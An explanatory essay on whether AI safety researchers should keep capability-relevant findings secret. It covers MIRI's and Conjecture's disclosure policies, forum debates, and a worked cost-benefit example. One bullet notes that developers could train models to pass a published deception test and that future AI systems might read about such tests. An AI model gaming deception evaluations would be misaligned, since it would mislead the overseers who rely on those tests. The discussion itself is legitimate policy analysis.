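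MIRI was looking for concepts that would let people think clearly about intelligence and alignment. Soares thought it was very hard to predict where such concepts might lead, and compared two cases from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which shows users how large an error could be but makes no calculation faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to how people discovered the methods that can. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them as widely as possible, but if they were like probability theory, publishing might do harm years later. Since it can take a long time to find out which, Soares favoured delay.

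The second reason was that many of the researchers avoided ideas that might have capability uses, because they had not had time to work out the consequences. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the rule, they could have an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. The only evidence is what MIRI's staff said about themselves, but the argument works even if none of the ideas turns out to be dangerous. Soares also gave reasons unrelated to side effects: MIRI was in a hurry, writing papers takes time, and few outsiders had got much from its earlier ones.

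Soares expected the rule to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, but thought research would still go faster overall. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he reported that the main project had "largely failed". It had tried to find a foundation for AI other than gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that trains today's neural networks. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". By then MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced. MIRI does not seem to have said whether the rule still applies.

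The project produced almost nothing that could have leaked, so the rule probably prevented little harm. The project's failure does not show that the rule was a mistake, since ambitious research done openly often fails too.

Better evidence about the downsides of secrecy comes from Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 on a small team that Soares mentored. In the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa says the team was "overly cautious with infosec". The fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities, and that if the team talked to other safety researchers, it might spread through them to OpenAI. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this.

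Soares kept most of his detailed views about how AI works from the team because those views were close to capability insights. The team also needed his approval to pass on anything he had told them. Since the team's goal was to absorb his way of thinking, its members could not easily separate his ideas from their own, so they had little reason to share anything. When they did discuss their work with an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

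Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He and Kwa agreed that the team had lacked research experience, so secrecy was at most one cause of its poor results. Kwa suggested that such a team work in public until it starts to produce impressive results and only then go private, which would give it criticism when it most needs it. A breakthrough might come all at once while the team was still public, but Kwa considered this unlikely.

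### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could speed up AI, not to information that might embarrass the company. Staff classify each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and only certain groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation, may know about a private one.

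Conjecture's examples include code or a new technique that trains networks faster, and the fact that Conjecture is using, or would like to use, a technique from published papers. That fact is valuable because it hints at which of thousands of published ideas a competent team takes seriously.

The company explained its use of small groups with some arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the probability that all of them do is

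0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

For a group of five, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Conjecture acknowledged that withholding research has a drawback, writing that 99% of ideas are "brain food", which is useful only when people share it.

This policy made it much easier to keep a project secret than to share it. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and the default was to agree. Making a secret project private required the consent of every member and of the company's "infohazard coordinator", its chief executive Connor Leahy. Making a private project public required every member's consent again, plus approval from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky, among others, for that role. Some asymmetry makes sense because nobody can take back a publication, but requiring unanimous consent lets one overcautious member block good work.

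Conjecture hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Conjecture later said that many people had supported the policy verbally but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. Anthropic has a less formal version. According to a statement quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, Anthropic treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release separately and has a formal review for difficult cases.

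Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) lists publishing its information hazard policy among the company's early achievements. A version with job titles in place of names is on the company's website as *Information Hazard Policy*. Conjecture does not seem to have published anything on what the policy prevented or what its drawbacks were. Successful secrecy leaves little evidence, but an organisation could still test its judgement about what to keep secret. It could write dated descriptions of its secrets and release each one after someone else has published the same idea. Readers could then see how many of the secrets had mattered and how long the organisation had been ahead.

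### How much should stay private?

The strictest proposal comes from a 2024 forum post whose author wants nearly all ideas about AI to stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers. The author argues that aligning a superintelligent AI is harder than building one, and that far more people, with far more money, are trying to build one, so almost any published insight helps them more than it helps alignment researchers. The author thinks that even a tiny push in the wrong direction counts, and that repeating a public idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. The author would judge each idea by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, and expects almost every paper to fail that test. Almost any paper would pass the world-ratio test while safety is far behind.

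When questioned, the author allowed exceptions for research on which goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, and said the post was partly meant to make people think before publishing. The author also admitted that nobody had built a system for sharing withheld research privately. Without one, most researchers who followed the advice would work alone and get even less criticism than Kwa's team did.

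One reply compared the sizes of the two fields. If more than ten people work on capabilities for each person working on safety, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up AI by less than 10%. A publishing ban that slowed safety research by half would mean losing half of all safety progress. By the formula Christiano used in the debate about RLHF, even if safety researchers are 10% of the field, their side effects cancel half the value of their work only if each of them advances capabilities half as much as someone who is trying to. That is five times his estimate. With Gan's lower exchange rate, each safety researcher would have to advance capabilities five times as much as a capabilities researcher. A general ban therefore does more harm than good unless safety researchers are unusually good at capabilities work, which the strict proposal's author suspects they are.

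Soares supports interpretability research but proposes that researchers stop publishing it once their understanding could significantly advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They would then share it within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use it to advance that frontier. When he wrote this, he thought the field was not close to that point and that ending open publication would hinder its growth. He also thought that openly published capabilities research was a far bigger problem.

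Under this plan, it is hard to know when the point has come. Researchers studying induction heads could not easily have foreseen H3. A network would also need members who could keep their promise, which may be hard because much of the best interpretability research now takes place in companies that also train frontier models.

Two interpretability researchers concluded in another forum post that no general rule would work. They recommended first circulating work with high capability potential among a few trusted people, and publishing the rest widely. They listed these factors:

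- **How basic the finding is.** A new insight into how networks work could change how developers design and train them. Tools that only detect something in a model carry less risk, and another example of a known result carries very little.
- **Who will read it.** Authors can send a private document, post on a safety forum, put a paper online or submit it to a conference. Most of the direct safety benefit comes from a small group of specialists, whereas most readers of a conference paper don't work on alignment.
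- **What publication adds.** It brings criticism, attracts newcomers and makes the research more respectable, which helps people get jobs and grants.
- **Whether it weakens a safety test.** Developers could train models to pass a published test for deception, and future AI systems might read about it themselves.
- **Whether authors can correct a mistake.** They can't withdraw an idea once others have read it.

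The two researchers also warned that five harmless minor papers are little evidence that a major one will be harmless. They advised people who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told beginners not to worry about their first project.

Some of the colleagues they consulted thought the decision should come earlier, because a team with a result too risky to publish would usually have done better to choose another project. This is good advice when the team can see the risk from the start, but in most of the cases that cause trouble, the risk comes as a surprise.

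### The case against holding back

The most direct criticism of this caution is *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a sarcastically titled forum post. It distinguishes three ways to slow AI down. Governments can restrict everyone, companies can agree to pause together, or worried individuals can avoid certain work or keep their results to themselves. The post criticizes only the third, because it affects nobody except people who already care about the risk.

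One argument against withholding alignment research is that researchers will avoid promising topics and stop speaking freely to each other, which will make their work worse. Another is that the people who build the most advanced systems can't apply work they don't see. A third is that anyone who learns how to align a general intelligence will have to learn a good deal about how to build one. If so, researchers who avoid everything with a capability use are avoiding the work most likely to succeed.

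The benefit of withholding is slightly slower AI progress. The post doesn't estimate how much slower, which leaves a gap in its argument that withholding does more harm than good. Christiano's guess that the whole safety field speeds up AI by less than 1% would support that argument for the average paper, but it is little help in judging the rare paper that turns out like RLHF.

In the comments, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that the downsides were real but disagreed with the author's advice to stop thinking about timelines altogether. He argued that some actions speed up AI a great deal for almost no safety benefit, and that people who have decided in advance to ignore timelines will not notice those actions. He would decide each case separately, which he finds "super annoying and stressful" because he never learns whether he was right.

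Byrnes also thought the post had overlooked a common case, in which a researcher has an idea about how to build AI that, if true, people will have to discover on the way to powerful AI. Byrnes would keep the idea private, because nothing is lost if it is false, and if it is true, someone else will eventually publish it and the researcher can then discuss the safety work that depends on it.

The rule is attractive because the researcher can keep thinking about the safety problem while waiting. However, other safety researchers lose that time, and the rule works only if whoever finds the idea next publishes it. A company that finds the idea today may use it for years without telling anyone. Byrnes would then still be waiting after the idea was in use, and the safety work that depended on it would be overdue.

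### Do leading labs use outsiders' ideas?

Another objection is that secrecy is mostly pointless because safety researchers' ideas seldom matter to frontier companies. Several people argued this in reply to the strict 2024 proposal.

They argued first that useful ideas are very hard to come by, and that most published papers make no difference to AI progress. Capabilities researchers are also hard to persuade, because they have their own plans and ignore most new ideas until they see strong experimental evidence or hear them from someone they respect. They lack knowledge of which ideas work. Finally, outsiders tend to overestimate how new their insights are, and a researcher who is too frightened to test an idea may keep believing it is more powerful than it is.

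Experienced researchers did poorly in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which fits the second point because it suggests that an untested idea is of little use to a developer. The objection is much weaker for tested results. One person who raised it agreed that anyone with an easy trick for training models more efficiently, and experiments showing that it works, should think again before publishing. RLHF had also been tested when companies adopted it.

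A research group should therefore be more careful about publishing a tested recipe than a speculation. Under its rule, MIRI also withheld speculations, reasoning that other people might make them useful five or ten years later. That can happen, but many other researchers would have time to find the same idea before then.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a university team has trained an AI grader to find subtle errors in long technical arguments. People could use it to supervise AI systems on work they can't check themselves. The team also finds that a model trained on the grader's scores needs 10% less computing to reach the same performance. The team's paper includes the method for training the grader and a test showing that existing graders miss many errors. The team's guesses below are invented.

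The team first asks who would benefit. It values the test at 2 days of the whole field's safety work and the recipe at 3 days, if every safety team can use both.

The team then considers who would use the paper for capabilities. Leading developers want better scores for tasks whose answers a program can't check, so they would be interested in the recipe. A 10% efficiency gain brings the frontier forward by about 11 days if the method is new to everyone, but the team sees a 40% chance that the leading developers already have the method. The test alone might speed them up by 0.2 days.

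The third question is how soon others would find the recipe. The team expects this to take six months, after which about 3 days of the lead would remain. It sees a 10% chance that dangerous AI will arrive before then. The expected speed-up from the recipe is

0.6 × (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 3) ≈ 2.3 days

Lastly, the team considers sharing the recipe with only 20 people on trusted safety teams, who could obtain 2 of its 3 days of value. If each has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the probability of a leak is 18%, which would speed up capabilities by an expected 0.4 days. On Gan's figures, losing a day does about as much harm as a day of safety research does good, so the team can subtract the 0.4 days from the 2, for a net gain of about 1.6 days.

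| Option | Safety gain | Expected speed-up | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Publish the test and share the recipe with 20 people | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Publish the test and withhold the recipe | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial sharing is the best option only if the 20 people reliably keep the secret. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it, a leak is more likely than not, and the net value of partial sharing falls to 2.3, slightly below that of publishing everything.

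The decision also depends on what the developers already know. If the team learned that none of them had the recipe, the expected speed-up would rise to 3.8 days. Publishing everything would then be worth only 1.0, less than publishing the test alone. An outside team can't easily find out whether developers have the recipe, which is the main reason to consult a trusted intermediary.

The result depends mostly on the exchange rate between lost time and safety work. If a lost day takes ten days of safety work to offset, as Christiano once suggested, publishing everything scores −20, sharing the recipe with 20 people scores about −2, and publishing only the test breaks even. Withholding everything at best ties with another option here, so the team should at least try to separate the safer part of its paper from the riskier part, though some papers can't be divided cleanly.

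### Safety research that labs keep to themselves

In 2025 and 2026, much of the withholding has happened inside the companies that train frontier models. MIRI's reason probably explains part of this, since scalable oversight, including the grader in the example, also helps capabilities. But a frontier company can still use a method it keeps secret to train stronger models, while nobody did that with the ideas MIRI and Conjecture kept secret.

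In the example, suppose a leading developer had found the recipe, used it in its next model and told nobody. The frontier would still move forward by the full 3.8 days, but only the developer's own safety team would benefit, gaining perhaps 1 day of the 3-day safety benefit. The net effect would be −2.8 days, compared with −0.8 if the developer had also published the recipe. Secrecy would mainly protect the developer's lead. It could still be good for safety if the developer used the lead to slow down at a dangerous moment, or if publication would help a reckless rival catch up.

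When companies withhold safety research, outsiders may spend months solving a problem that one company solved a year earlier, or choose an approach that several have tried and abandoned. Smaller developers, including those that release open-weight models, go without safety techniques that larger ones already use. Nobody outside can check whether a technique works as well as its developer believes, and Kwa's experience suggests that even a short conversation with an outsider can reveal serious problems.

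A company could avoid some of these losses by publishing which problems it has worked on, how it tested its solutions and what failed, while keeping the implementation details private. Conjecture would object that this still shows rivals where to look. That is a real drawback for a technique that makes training cheaper, but a competitor can copy much less from a report that a safety method failed.
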